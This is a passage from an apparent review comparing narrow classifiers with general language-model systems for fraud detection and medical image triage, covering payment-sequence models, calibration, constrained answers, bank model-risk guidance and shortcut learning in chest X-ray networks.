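| Honest payments flagged | Frauds caught | False alarms | Precision |
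|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 800 | 4,995 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 800 | 999 | 44% |
| 0.05% | 800 | 500 | 62% |

Raising recall to 90% in the first row would increase precision to only 15%. The European bank's figures imply that its system flags 0.03% of legitimate payments. A challenger model with 99% specificity, which would be excellent for most of the medical products in earlier sections, would produce about 42,000 false alarms a day at that bank.

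Counting frauds also ignores how much money each one costs. *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning* compares ways of training the same kind of tree model on Sparkov, a simulated dataset. Two of these methods scored almost the same on a standard measure of ranking (0.930 and 0.931). But among the 1% of payments ranked as riskiest, fraud made up 47% of the money with one method and 58% with the other. A company that reports only one measure therefore has some freedom to choose a flattering one.

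### Late labels and opponents who adapt

A bank often learns that it missed a fraud only when the cardholder disputes the payment, sometimes weeks later. The newest payments are the most likely to show a new method of fraud, but nobody yet knows which of them are fraudulent. A fair test has to include this delay. *SR-Fraud* (2026) compares a language-model agent with CatBoost, including a version of CatBoost that is retrained every month with the same label delay as the agent.

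Criminals also change what they do when a bank starts blocking them. A thief who finds that a bank blocks large purchases can switch to small ones, whereas a bleed on a brain scan doesn't change in response to the model that detects it. Locking a medical device's model keeps its tested error rates meaningful, but a locked fraud model would slowly get worse as criminals adapted.

The system in *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* (2026) keeps resetting its alert threshold, based on recent scores, to keep false alarms within the number the bank can handle. This protects analysts from too many alerts when shopping habits change. In a sudden attack, though, the threshold could rise along with the scores and let through some fraud that the old threshold would have caught.

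### Two different challengers

Payment-sequence models learn from payment records instead of ordinary text. *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) describes one from Revolut, a British financial technology company. Revolut trained it on the histories of 26 million users, covering 24 billion events such as card payments, trades and taps in the app. The software breaks each event into fields, values and times, and groups amounts into size bands. It then hides some of these pieces, and the model learns to fill them in from the rest. Revolut then adapts the model to a task such as fraud detection by training small added parts, equal to 2–4% of its weights. The adapted model produces a score, so the bank can set a threshold as before.

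A language model trained on text receives the payment as a sentence, such as "The amount is $12, the card is a credit card, and the email address is a Gmail address." Supporters point out that such a model can read text that decision-tree models ignore. *Reinforcement Learning of Large Language Models for Interpretable Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2026) also argues that a language model may adapt to new fraud with few new examples, while older models need retraining on large labelled datasets.

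Payments resemble language only partly. Gautam Kedia, who leads applied machine learning at the payment company Stripe, said in a comment quoted by The Stack that payments have structure and a sequence in time, but fewer distinct tokens and less that resembles grammar. Stripe didn't know in advance whether the approach behind language models would work on payments.

### What the payment companies report

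*TransactionGPT* (2025) describes Visa's model of payment sequences, and *Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025) describes the Brazilian bank Nubank's model for credit decisions. Stripe announced a model trained on tens of billions of payments, and Mastercard introduced its own in *Meet Mastercard's new generative AI model* (Flinter, 2026). The companies themselves reported all the results below.

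| Company | Task | Change from the existing model or method |
|---|---|---|
| Revolut | Fraud | Precision +16.7%, recall +64.7% |
| Revolut | Money laundering | −47.1% on a measure combining precision and recall |
| Visa | Anomalous payments | +22.5% on an undisclosed measure |
| Stripe | Card testing at large businesses | Detection rate +64% |
| Nubank | Credit default | AUC +1.25% |
| Mastercard | Not specified | Better than standard methods, no figure |

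(In card testing, criminals try out many stolen card numbers to see which ones still work.)

These are relative changes, so their meaning depends on the starting rate. Because no detector can catch more than 100% of fraud, a 64.7% rise means Revolut's earlier model caught at most 61% of the cases in this test. The same limit applies to Stripe's earlier detection of card testing. A bank whose trees already catch 83% of fraud could raise its recall by at most 20%.

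A large percentage doesn't show that the gain came from using a general model, either. According to TechInformed, Mastercard said in February 2024 that a narrower fraud product had improved detection by an average of 20% and reduced false positives by over 85%. Flinter gives no comparable figures for the new model, but says that current models often flag expensive, infrequent purchases such as a wedding ring, and that the new one is better at recognizing them as legitimate.

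Stripe's *Optimizing payments at scale* also reports that the company's whole fraud system reduces fraud by 38% on average and blocks fewer than 0.05% of legitimate payments. The 0.05% presumably doesn't include payments lost when Stripe asks for an extra identity check, which leads some honest customers to give up. Stripe was already using deep neural networks for fraud, so its results provide little evidence about how a general model compares with trees.

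### Is it the general training that helps?

Revolut's paper has the best evidence on this. Ostroukhov and colleagues compared a version of their medium-sized model that had general training with one of the same design trained only on the fraud task. General training raised precision by 8% and recall by 17%. The generally trained version also beat Revolut's old fraud model by 12.3% in precision and 66.4% in recall. These figures imply that the version trained only on fraud would have beaten the old model by about 4% in precision and 42% in recall.

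General training helped, but most of the gain in recall seems to have come from a new kind of network with access to raw histories. A bank could get that part of the gain with a new narrow classifier. In the small model, adding customer profile information, such as the account's type and age, also raised fraud recall by 85.6%.

Visa's results show how much the old engineered features still matter. With about 400 of them, the best version of TransactionGPT beat the production model by 22.5%. Two versions given only basic facts about each payment, such as the time, amount and merchant, did 87% and 90.5% worse than the production model. Payment history clearly helped only after Visa found a better way to combine it with the features. Before that, a version given sequences of eight payments did no better than a simpler network given a single payment. Another Visa model, *TREASURE* (2025), adds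 signals from the payment network, such as the codes banks send when they decline a payment.

Nubank found much the same in credit scoring. On a smaller benchmark, a model that read only the transactions did worse than one that used only the engineered features, and combining the two worked best. The full system improved AUC by 1.25%, which would raise a model's score from 0.80 to 0.81. Braithwaite and colleagues say this is three times the usual gain from a successful upgrade. They compared the full system with a LightGBM ensemble trained on the same 203 million rows, which makes this the clearest company comparison with tree-based models, although it concerns unpaid debts rather than fraud.

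Revolut's general model, PRAGMA, may have done poorly on money laundering because it processes each customer's history separately. Launderers move money between accounts, and the existing model has features that describe those links. The comparison also put PRAGMA at a slight disadvantage, because for this task Revolut trained only a simple final stage and left the general model unchanged. On fraud, adapting the model itself improved precision by a further 24%, but a similar gain on money laundering would close only part of the gap.

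There is fairly good evidence that payment-sequence models can improve a fraud system that already has good features. The evidence that they can replace the whole system is weaker, and for money laundering, the evidence suggests they cannot.

### A payment written as a sentence

*Understanding Structured Financial Data with LLMs* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2025) tested six open language models on four public fraud datasets, using 8,000 payments from each. The models rated each payment's fraud risk from 1 to 5, first from the payment alone and then with 20 similar past payments, each labelled as fraudulent or honest. A rating of 4 or 5 counted as a flag.

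The table shows F1 scores, which combine recall and precision. For the language models, it shows the best score among the six on each dataset. TabM is a neural network designed for tables of data.

| Dataset | Language model, payment alone | Language model with similar cases | XGBoost | TabM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCF | 0.02 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| CCFRAUD | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
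| PAYSIM | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.92 |

On their own, the language models performed close to chance. Adding similar cases improved their results greatly, but at least one specialised model still did better on every dataset, even though the comparison favoured the language models by using the best of six each time. The language models beat XGBoost on CCFRAUD and PAYSIM, which Tan and colleagues describe as closer to toy datasets.

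The language models may also have contributed little to the improvement. A random forest, another kind of tree ensemble, selected the ten features they were given. The PAYSIM test contained only 13 frauds. For 11 of them, all the similar cases were frauds, and for the other two, none were. Every language model caught 11 of the 13 frauds (85%), so copying the labels of the similar cases would have caught as many.

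These were 2025 models small enough to run inside a bank, and newer ones may be better. Time and cost are further obstacles, but Tan and colleagues did not measure them. Visa measured time on a different task, predicting the type of shop a customer would pay next. Llama2-7B, an older language model that Visa had fine-tuned, took 84.9 milliseconds, while the payment-sequence model took 0.27 milliseconds and was more accurate.

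At 84.9 milliseconds per payment, Llama2-7B would need about 99 hours of GPU time to classify the European bank's 4.2 million daily payments. Between four and five GPUs running all day could handle that, with spares for busy periods. But that speed is for picking a category only. A model that reads 20 past cases and explains its rating would need far longer, and the bank has 200 milliseconds in total for each payment.

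Nubank's system avoids the time limit because it scores customers once a day instead of during each purchase. Scoring over 100 million customers takes about five hours on 60 GPUs, or roughly 11 milliseconds of GPU time per customer. Two versions of Qwen3, a pretrained language model, were slightly less accurate in the same system than Nubank's own design and took 3.7 and 9 times as long to train (Braithwaite et al.). Writing each transaction as text took about four times as many tokens, so less of the customer's history fitted into the model.

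### The rules for banks

US bank regulators have no equivalent of FDA clearance for fraud models. In 2011 they issued guidance on model risk, the harm a bank can suffer by relying on a model's output. On 17 April 2026 they replaced that guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the OCC issued to national banks as *Model Risk Management* (2026).

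Under the new guidance, a bank generally validates a model before using it, though an urgent need can justify starting earlier with tighter limits or closer monitoring. The bank compares the model's outputs with what happened and keeps checking whether its performance deteriorates. People with enough independence and expertise should be able to challenge the model and get it changed. A bank that buys a model is still expected to validate it, even if the vendor keeps the code and data secret.

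This guidance describes good practice sensibly, but it is much weaker than premarket clearance. The regulators expect it to matter mainly to banks with over $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticize a bank just for departing from it. They can still act if a bank's poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because these are "novel and rapidly evolving". Other AI models are covered, so the guidance clearly applies to tree ensembles. It probably also applies to PRAGMA, if Revolut uses it in a US bank, because Revolut built the model to produce scores rather than open-ended content. It is less clear whether the guidance covers Visa's model, which can both score transactions and generate future ones, or Mastercard's, which the company calls generative AI, because the footnote does not define the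 term. A bank could argue that a fraud score from such a model is outside the guidance, even though it could validate that score in exactly the same way as a score from its old model.

The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that generative tools remain subject to general risk-management expectations and that the regulators plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI. According to a critical article in American Banker, banks have to work out the details themselves in the meantime.

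The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B also require a US lender that turns someone down for credit to give the specific main reasons, at least on request. This duty generally doesn't apply when a bank declines a single card payment at the till, but it would apply to a US lender that used a model like Nubank's to refuse a loan. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring among the documents the April revision withdrew, but the withdrawal doesn't change the Act.

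For tree models, lenders can use SHAP values, which split the difference between a person's score and the average score into a contribution from each feature. If missed payments account for most of the difference, the lender can give them as the reason. A payment-sequence model condenses a person's history into a list of unnamed numbers, so someone has to trace the score back to events the applicant would recognize.

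A language model can easily write reasons for a rating, but they may not be what determined it. Tan and colleagues describe how one model rated a fraudulent payment of about $12. Without similar cases to refer to, it rated the risk 2 and cited the small amount and the Gmail address as reassuring. When it was given similar cases, it rated the risk 4 and cited the same two facts as signs of fraud. The second answer was right and reflected patterns in the cases. But a lender couldn't safely send an applicant an explanation like this without checking what had determined the rating.

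### Work that needs reading

Language models are more useful for work related to the fraud score, such as explaining it, than for producing it. A fraud analyst may want to know why one payment scored much higher than a similar one last month. In *A Controlled LLM Workflow*, ordinary software finds the similar payments and calculates how each feature contributed to the two scores. A language model then writes the comparison, and another program checks it against the recorded evidence before the analyst sees it. That check can catch an invented number but probably not misleading emphasis.

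*Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* likewise leaves detection to XGBoost and uses agents to investigate cases. An agent's mistake can still mislead the analyst, but the bank keeps a fraud score with known error rates, and the agents don't have to answer within 200 milliseconds.

Disputed payments involve even more reading. Visa and Mastercard each publish hundreds of pages of rules, and a business has to match its evidence to the stated reason for the dispute. Stripe is building agents to read the rules and assemble the evidence. It says its existing system, trained on the outcomes of past disputes, has helped early users win 13% more disputes. No fraud classifier does this job, so a language model would not be replacing one here.

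Language models can also supply information to a scoring model. Visa used one to turn written descriptions of merchant categories into numbers, and the gain over its production model rose from 19.2% to 22.5%. Revolut had less success with a pretrained text model for payment descriptions, as fraud precision rose by 3.8% but recall fell by 0.7%.

### Scoring the same live payments

A bank could settle much of the dispute by running the old and new models side by side. Both would score every payment within the same time limit, but the bank would act only on the old model's scores. It would retrain both models on the same schedule, with the same delay in labels.

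By the formula used for the mammography trial, the test would need about 1,960 frauds if the models disagreed on 10% of them and the bank would accept a loss of two percentage points in recall. The European bank has that many in less than a day, so sample size would not be a problem. The bank should still run the test for several months, to include new fraud methods and seasonal changes, and then wait for the last disputes to arrive.

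Blocked payments are a more serious problem, because the bank may never find out whether a payment the old model blocked was legitimate. To find out, it would have to let a small random sample of these payments through, perhaps with a cap on the amount. At the European bank, a sample of 1% of flagged payments would be about 39 a day, some 28 of them fraudulent. The losses would be real but modest for a large bank.

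Criminals respond only to the model that blocks them, so a side-by-side test in which only the old model makes decisions can't show how well the new one holds up against people trying to beat it. To measure that, the bank would have to randomly assign cardholders to the two models and let each make decisions for its group.

The test should also include decision trees that receive the general model's summary of each customer as extra features, and a network of the same design as the general model trained only on fraud. If either did as well as the general model, the bank could get the same improvement and keep a narrow classifier. The results should include each model's recall at the same false-alarm rate, the money saved, the slowest response times and the cost per million payments.

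Companies may already have many of these answers. Stripe runs dozens of live experiments a week on the messages it sends to banks and can detect even small effects within hours. But Revolut withholds its absolute results as commercially sensitive, and Visa withholds its results under company policy. An outside auditor could publish the comparison without naming the bank.

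## What limiting the answers restores

When developers restrict a general model to a list of answers, hospitals can count its mistakes again. If the model also returns a probability for each answer, a hospital can set a threshold and test the results much as a bank tests a fraud score, whatever kind of model produced it. But restricting the answers doesn't make the model as accurate as a good narrow classifier, and the probabilities usually need to be recalibrated on local cases before anyone acts on them.

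### Three ways to force a choice

Before a language model writes a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Grammar-constrained decoding changes those probabilities. The developer supplies a grammar, which is a formal description of every permitted answer. For a question about whether an implant can go into an MRI scanner, the permitted answers might be "MR Safe", "MR Conditional" and "MR Unsafe". At each step, the software sets the probability of any token that cannot lead to a permitted answer to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. All three answers begin with "MR", so the token after that determines the answer.

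The output then always fits the list, even if the model would otherwise have written something else. Suppose a model asked about a bleed would start with "I cannot tell" 90% of the time, "yes" 6% and "no" 4%. A yes/no grammar rescales the probability of "yes" to 60% and removes "I cannot tell", which was the most useful answer.

Another method, which Erickson and Salehi used, is to read the probability of each option's letter as the first token of the reply. Their example is a question about the type of an MRI scan, where A is T1, B is T1c, C is T2 and D is FLAIR. The server returns logarithms of the probabilities:

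| Token | Log-probability | Probability | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | −0.22 | 0.803 | 0.81 |
| D | −1.70 | 0.183 | 0.18 |
| A | −5.30 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| The | −6.00 | 0.002 | dropped |

B is too unlikely to appear, so it gets 0.00. The rescaling is a softmax over the letters:

p(C) = e^−0.22 ÷ (e^−0.22 + e^−1.70 + e^−5.30) = 0.803 ÷ 0.990 = 0.81

The answer is T2, with a probability of 81%. Rescaling has the same weakness here as in the yes/no example. If the model had given each letter only a tenth as much probability and put the rest on words such as "unclear", the final column would be the same. The method also needs a separate call for each question, and many hosted services restrict access to the log-probabilities.

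A decision model has a final stage built for choosing. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MedJev*, describe one for medical images, based on the small open model Qwen3.5-4B. The software puts the images, the question and all the options into one prompt, with a marker after each option and another at the end. The model processes this prompt once and produces a list of numbers at each marker. The final stage then scores each option by how well its numbers match those at the end:

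sₖ = (q · vₖ) ÷ √d + cₖ

Here the list q comes from the end marker, the list vₖ comes from the marker after option k, and d is the length of each list. MedJev averages several such matches. The term cₖ is a correction from a small trained network, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The developers removed the part of the model that predicts words, so MedJev can't write a sentence.

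A decision model uses the same final stage for any list of options, including one that nobody has tested, whereas Aidoc's cleared triage products have fixed findings.

### Seven radiology tasks

Erickson and Salehi's study is the most direct comparison of letter probabilities with decision models in radiology. They ran five models on 4,435 cases without training any of them on the tasks. Two were decision models, Clef (27 billion parameters) and d1 (3 billion). The other three were generative models that answered with a letter: Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma 4 31B and the medically trained MedGemma 1.5 4B. Clef's developers built it from Qwen3.8-27B, so comparing the two gives a fair idea of what the final stage adds.

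| Task | Cases | AUC, Qwen | AUC, Clef | Calibration error, Qwen | Calibration error, Clef |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Findings in chest CT reports | 1,000 | 0.992 | 0.989 | 0.015 | 0.026 |
| Findings in chest X-ray reports | 1,000 | 0.989 | 0.988 | 0.015 | 0.024 |
| MRI safety of devices, from text | 999 | 0.762 | 0.741 | 0.090 | 0.085 |
| Lines and tubes on chest X-rays | 500 | 0.766 | 0.812 | 0.255 | 0.025 |
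| Findings on chest CT volumes | 100 | 0.668 | 0.749 | 0.436 | 0.072 |
| Motion blur on brain MRI | 436 | 0.709 | 0.625 | 0.534 | 0.515 |
| Type of brain MRI scan | 400 | 0.989 | 0.992 | 0.168 | 0.349 |

Both models did very well when a report already stated the finding, and Qwen needed no special final stage. The chest CT volumes were much harder. Only 17% of the findings were present, but Qwen answered "yes" to 88% of the questions about findings, and 27.7% of its answers were right. Clef answered "yes" to 19%, and 77.8% of its answers were right.

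That is a big improvement, but a system that always answered "no" would have scored 83%. Clef's AUC of 0.749 is also far below the 0.974 or more that Aidoc reported for each finding on its list, though Aidoc was tested on different findings and scans. For lung nodules, the most common finding in the test, both Clef and Qwen ranked cases slightly worse than guessing.

Part of Qwen's bias may come from how the software combined CT slices. It sent each volume as about 48 separate slices and kept the highest probability of a finding on any of them. If a model wrongly answered "yes" on 4% of slices, and its errors were independent, 86% of healthy volumes would get a false "yes". Combining slices can't be the whole explanation, because Clef's slices went through the same process. Qwen also answered "yes" to 65% of the questions about lines and tubes, where each case was a single X-ray and 13% of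 the labels applied.

On those X-rays, Clef had the opposite bias. It answered "yes" only 2.7% of the time, and never for the five rarest labels. Its accuracy of 87.1% is about what a system that always answered "no" would get, but its calibration error of 0.025 was the lowest of the five models on that task. A hospital that chose among them by calibration error alone would pick a model that rarely reports a finding.

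When identifying the type of brain scan, Clef had an overall accuracy of 88.8% and recognized 90 of the 100 FLAIR scans, the type that Qwen never chose. But Clef's calibration error was twice Qwen's, because Clef was right much more often than its probabilities implied.

No model made usable decisions about motion blur. Clef, Qwen and d1 each labelled at least 99% of the scans "none or minimal", although 70% had moderate or severe blur. MedGemma ranked the scans most accurately, with an AUC of 0.821, but labelled 93% of them "severe". Averaging about 42 slices may have hidden blur that was visible on only a few.

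Clef ran with different software and numerical precision from Qwen, so some of the differences between them may not come from the final stage. *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (Yang, Vrettos and colleagues, 2026), a larger study that tested four decision models on 86 tasks, supports the same general conclusion. With reasoning switched off, Clef and its generative parent were about equally accurate, but Clef's median calibration error was 0.07, compared with 0.13 for its parent. The final stage mostly improves the model's probabilities rather than its ability to read a scan.

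Yang and colleagues also compared the best decision model on each task with the best published result, which often came from a model trained for that task. The decision model matched or beat the published result on 13 of 26 text tasks but only 8 of 35 imaging tasks, with a median gap of 0.17 on imaging. The best AUC was 0.54 for detecting blood clots in the lungs on CT scans, barely above guessing, and 0.90 for detecting bleeding on head CT scans. The 0.90 is respectable for a model with no training on the task, but a hospital can already buy a cleared detector that had an AUC of 0.94 in its own test.

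### Correcting the scores

Some of these faults are easy to repair with labelled local cases. The most common method, temperature scaling, uses those cases to fit a single number, the temperature. It then divides all the log-probabilities by the temperature and applies the softmax again. A temperature of 2 changes an overconfident 90% against 10% to 75% against 25%.

Temperature scaling never changes which option comes first, so it couldn't have made Qwen choose FLAIR. To change the answer, the hospital needs a separate correction for each option. In the MRI example, multiplying the FLAIR probability by five and rescaling gives FLAIR 52% and T2 47%, so the answer changes to FLAIR. On a true T2 scan where FLAIR had only 2%, the same correction would leave T2 far ahead. Erickson and Salehi cite Yang and colleagues, who found that correcting generative models in this way for their bias toward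 certain options eliminated or reversed 5 of the 16 significant advantages of decision models.

Recalibration can't add information that the confidence score lacks. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that is 80% confident in every answer and right 80% of the time, so its calibration error is zero. All its errors come from confusing minutes with hours. Anyone who looked at the questions could predict the errors, but the score is the same for every question. If the model had started at 90% confidence, recalibrating it to 80% would have cut the average squared error from 0.17 to 0.16 without revealing which answers were wrong.

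A hospital can also fix a model that outputs "yes" too often by changing its threshold, but no threshold will make a model useful for detecting nodules if it ranks them worse than guessing would.

### Answering only the confident cases

When each answer has a probability, a hospital can also accept the answers with high probabilities and send the rest to a doctor. Similarly, the second version of RadLE rewarded models for declining doubtful cases.

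Limiting MedJev to the test questions it was most confident about would raise its accuracy from 62.3% to 92.7%. It would then answer only about 5,200 of the 36,286 questions (14.4%), and about 380 of those answers would still be wrong. A doctor would have to answer the other 31,000, on which MedJev's accuracy was about 57%. These results are also weak evidence of how MedJev would perform in a hospital, because 92% of the test questions were about figures from biomedical papers. The developers had also trained MedJev on other questions from the same four collections, and a hospital's own cases would resemble that training data less closely than the test questions did.

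Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern with models that had no such training. Keeping only the more confident half of the answers raised accuracy from 76–83% to 96–99% on text tasks and from 66–70% to 79–91% on imaging tasks.

An average over many tasks can make this look more useful than it is. In *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?*, Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models, including Jev, the commercial product that made decision models popular, on 15 medical datasets. With a cut-off of 90% and the better of two scoring methods, most of Jev's accepted answers came from two datasets on which it was already more than 94% accurate. Two of the harder datasets contributed none, so a hospital would have received almost no help with the hard questions.

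The scoring method mattered a good deal. Jev can compare all the options at once, or it can answer a separate yes/no question about each one, with the software then rescaling those answers.

| Jev, answers with at least 90% probability | All options at once | One option at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers accepted | 40–42% | 19–25% |
| Accuracy of accepted answers | 79–80% | 90–97% |

(The ranges cover two versions of Jev.) When one version compared all the options at once, it gave 1,819 answers a probability of exactly 1, and 102 of them were wrong. No cut-off can separate those errors from the correct answers with the same probability. Asking about one option at a time removed these false certainties, and Jev's accepted answers were still more accurate with this method when the researchers accepted equal numbers from both. But the same change made the confident answers worse for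 D3-27B, an open decision model that was slightly more accurate than Jev overall, so a hospital would have to test the scoring method along with the model.

### How many local labels

Erickson and Salehi recommend using a few hundred labelled local cases per task to set thresholds and check calibration. *From Retrieval to Typed Decisions* (2026), which builds small decision models for biomedical text, sets aside at most 400 labelled items to fit the temperature. That seems reasonable because the temperature is a single parameter. A few hundred cases are too few to set a threshold for a rare finding, because 300 scans would contain only about six cases of a finding present in 2% of patients.

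To be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the accepted answers are wrong, a hospital would have to check 59 of them and find no errors, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. If the model is confident in 14.4% of cases, as MedJev was, the hospital would need about 410 labelled cases to get those 59. MedJev would very probably fail this test, because 7.3% of its confident answers were wrong.

In *Adapt or Calibrate?*, Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026) measured how many labels it takes to find a threshold that keeps errors among accepted answers below 20%, with 95% confidence. They tested five open vision-language models on three sets of questions about medical images. No threshold covering all five models met this standard with 250 labels or fewer. With 1,000 labels on one dataset, they could accept 6.8% of answers by using all the labels to set the threshold, or 37.6% by using half of them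 to train a better measure of confidence. On a pathology dataset, they could accept only 11.4% even with 2,500 labels.

A hospital would use one model rather than five, and the stronger models did better. For each of the three most accurate models, about 1,000 labels were enough to accept around half the answers on the easiest dataset. But no model met a 5% error limit at any number of labels tested. The models wrote short free-text answers and were right only 31–72% of the time, so a more accurate model choosing from a fixed list of answers would probably need fewer labels.

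When the researchers picked a threshold that kept errors under 20% on the local labels, without allowing for chance, the error rate on new questions exceeded 20% in 409 of 778 trials. When they allowed for chance, it exceeded 20% in 1 of 210.

These labels are good for only one task. In *Decision and System One Models in Rheumatology*, Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues (2026) gave several models exam questions and then descriptions of real cases from the same specialty. On the exam, 98.5% of the answers to which Jev gave a probability of at least 90% were right. On the cases, only 11 of 13 such answers were right, and Jev's average probability across all its answers was 66%, though half of them were wrong. Thirteen answers are too few for a precise estimate, but a hospital clearly shouldn't apply a threshold set on exam questions to its patients.

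### What a list cannot do

A list ensures that each answer is valid, but answers that look orderly can still be wrong. On a set of fetal heart recordings, Du and colleagues found that Jev was right 21–28% of the time, while always giving the most common answer would have scored 53.5%. In the MedJev study, d1 scored exactly 37.5% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, which was the share of the smaller group, so it may well have given the same answer every time.

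A system limited to a list of answers also can't output a finding that isn't on the list. In 18 of Madrid-García and colleagues' cases, the correct diagnosis was missing from the options, so every possible answer was wrong. Six of the nine model set-ups still gave at least one of these answers a probability of 90% or more.

Adding a "none of the above" option helps less than one would hope. In the 18 cases where the right diagnosis was not available, GPT-6 Luna, a general model that OpenAI also offers with answers limited to a list, chose this option 4 times, and the stronger GPT-6 Sol never chose it. Laya, a small decision model, chose it in 9 of those cases, but also in 32 of the 52 cases where the right diagnosis was available.

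Du and colleagues ran a bigger test of the same weakness, replacing the correct answer with "none of the above" in 2,382 questions. Accuracy fell for 21 of the 23 models. Even on questions it had answered correctly before the change, Jev chose "none of the above" only about 70% of the time, and otherwise chose an answer it had not chosen before. Adding an "abstain" option made little difference. Jev used it for about 4% of questions, and its accuracy on the rest was at most half a point higher than before.

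The form of the question can also change the answer. *TypedBench* (2026), a benchmark for decision models, cites a test in which rewording a question changed accuracy by 33 percentage points. When Zhang and colleagues shuffled the options, MedJev's average accuracy fell by only one point, but on cases with several images, the model missed 13% of the questions it had previously answered correctly and correctly answered others it had missed. Narrow classifiers avoid this problem because they don't take a written question or a list of options. A hospital that adopts a decision model should therefore lock the prompt as well as the weights.

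Finally, a probability doesn't show that the model used the scan. PathoJev's high accuracy without its slides was one warning. When Khanmohammadi and colleagues replaced medical images with blank ones, the models lost 61% of their correct answers, so the images mattered overall. The researchers then substituted unrelated photographs and looked at the answers that stayed the same. None of the trained confidence measures was lower for those answers, so a threshold on such a measure would not reliably filter out answers that ignored the patient's scan.

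### What is lost without free text

A fixed answer omits explanations, unexpected findings and caveats such as "probably, but check the kidney function". Studies of its effect on accuracy partly mix the effect of limiting answers to a list with the effect of not reasoning first. Yang and colleagues found that generative models were 3 to 5 percentage points more accurate than the decision models related to them. On five tasks that required clinical judgement, such as deciding how urgently a patient needs care, the gap for the two open models was 11 and 15 points. Both kinds of model had to choose from the list, but the generative models could reason first, so most of the decision models' loss of accuracy probably comes from skipping the reasoning.

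In the rheumatology study, using a stronger model mattered more than reasoning. GPT-6 Sol got 76.9% of the cases right with reasoning and 75.0% without, while the decision models ranged from 9.6% to 63.5%. The decision models also had no practical advantage in calibration over GPT-6 Sol, even though GPT-6 Sol wrote its probabilities out as text, which is supposed to be the weak point of generative models. All 23 of its answers with a stated probability of at least 90% were right.

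The main advantage of limiting a model to a list of answers is speed and cost. *System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 models and found that a reasoning model was the most accurate, at about 70 times the cost of a fast language model. That difference matters when sorting millions of old reports, but it hardly matters for a difficult diagnosis, since GPT-6 Sol cost at most about half a cent per case in the rheumatology study. Limiting a model to a list makes sense when the answer is already in the text and the list is complete. When a patient might have something unusual, the saving is small and the correct diagnosis could be missing from the list.

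Hospitals can also keep the free text and check it using a model limited to a fixed list of answers. In *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) split each drafted report into single statements and asked Jev whether a doctor's report on the same scan supported, contradicted or did not address each one. They then checked the statements in the doctor's report against the draft to find omissions. In a separate test, Jev was very good at detecting when a finding had been changed from present to absent, with an AUC of 0.977. The check cost less than three cents per 100 pairs of reports, not counting the work of splitting them into statements.

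Its scores agreed only moderately with radiologists' counts of errors, and less well on the errors that mattered clinically. A slower method that used a full language model did better on those errors. Both methods need a doctor's report to compare against. A hospital can therefore use them to help test a drafting system on past scans, but not to check a new draft before a radiologist has read the scan.

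## Whether errors can be predicted

A hospital needs to know which inputs a model is likely to get wrong, as well as how often it fails overall. An error is predictable if people can tell in advance which inputs cause it, how often it happens on those inputs, and whether it will be a missed disease or a false alarm. One type of error by the Annalise bleed detector came close to this standard. In its maker's tests, the detector missed about twice as large a share of one kind of bleed on scans with thick slices as on scans with thin ones. A hospital that knows this can scan in thin slices or have someone read the thick-slice scans sooner.

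Narrow classifiers for chest X-rays have failed in ways that nobody expected, although researchers were then able to find out why. This history only partly supports the claim, often made by defenders of narrow classifiers, that their errors are easier to predict than those of general language-model systems.

### Shortcuts in narrow classifiers

In shortcut learning, a model relies on incidental features that accompany the disease in the training data. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) gave the best-known demonstration in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the US National Institutes of Health. Its AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places, but 0.815 on X-rays from an Indiana hospital system that was not in the training data.

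Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and only 1.2% of the NIH ones, so the network could do well by recognizing the hospital. About 91% of all the pneumonia X-rays came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the X-rays without pneumonia came from NIH. A model that flagged every Mount Sinai X-ray would therefore have a sensitivity of about 91% and a specificity of about 80%. Because such a model gives only two possible scores, its AUC is the average of those two figures, or about 0.86. Zech and colleagues tried this on their test set and got an AUC of 0.861. Within each hospital, where recognizing the hospital doesn't help, their network's AUC was only 0.805 and 0.733.

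They then checked whether a network could tell the hospitals apart, and it correctly identified the source of more than 99.9% of the X-rays from both NIH and Mount Sinai. (General slide models in pathology also pick up features specific to each hospital.) Finally, they built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each of the two hospitals. When it was about ten times as common at one as at the other, scores rose on new X-rays from those hospitals but not on X-rays from Indiana. This suggests that the model will tend to raise false alarms on images that resemble Mount Sinai's and miss pneumonia on images that resemble NIH's.

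A more extreme case comes from the COVID-19 pandemic, when several teams reported networks that detected the disease on chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such networks from the same kind of data. The positive X-rays were 408 images from journal figures and websites, and the negative ones came from NIH, so any consistent difference between the two sources perfectly separated positive from negative. The networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain.

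Heatmaps highlighted the letters that mark a patient's left or right side, and the edges of the image. Because a heatmap is only suggestive evidence, the researchers swapped the letters between a positive and a negative X-ray. The predicted odds of COVID-19 moved with the letters, and changed more than when the researchers swapped random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbones to the top of the image also raised the odds.

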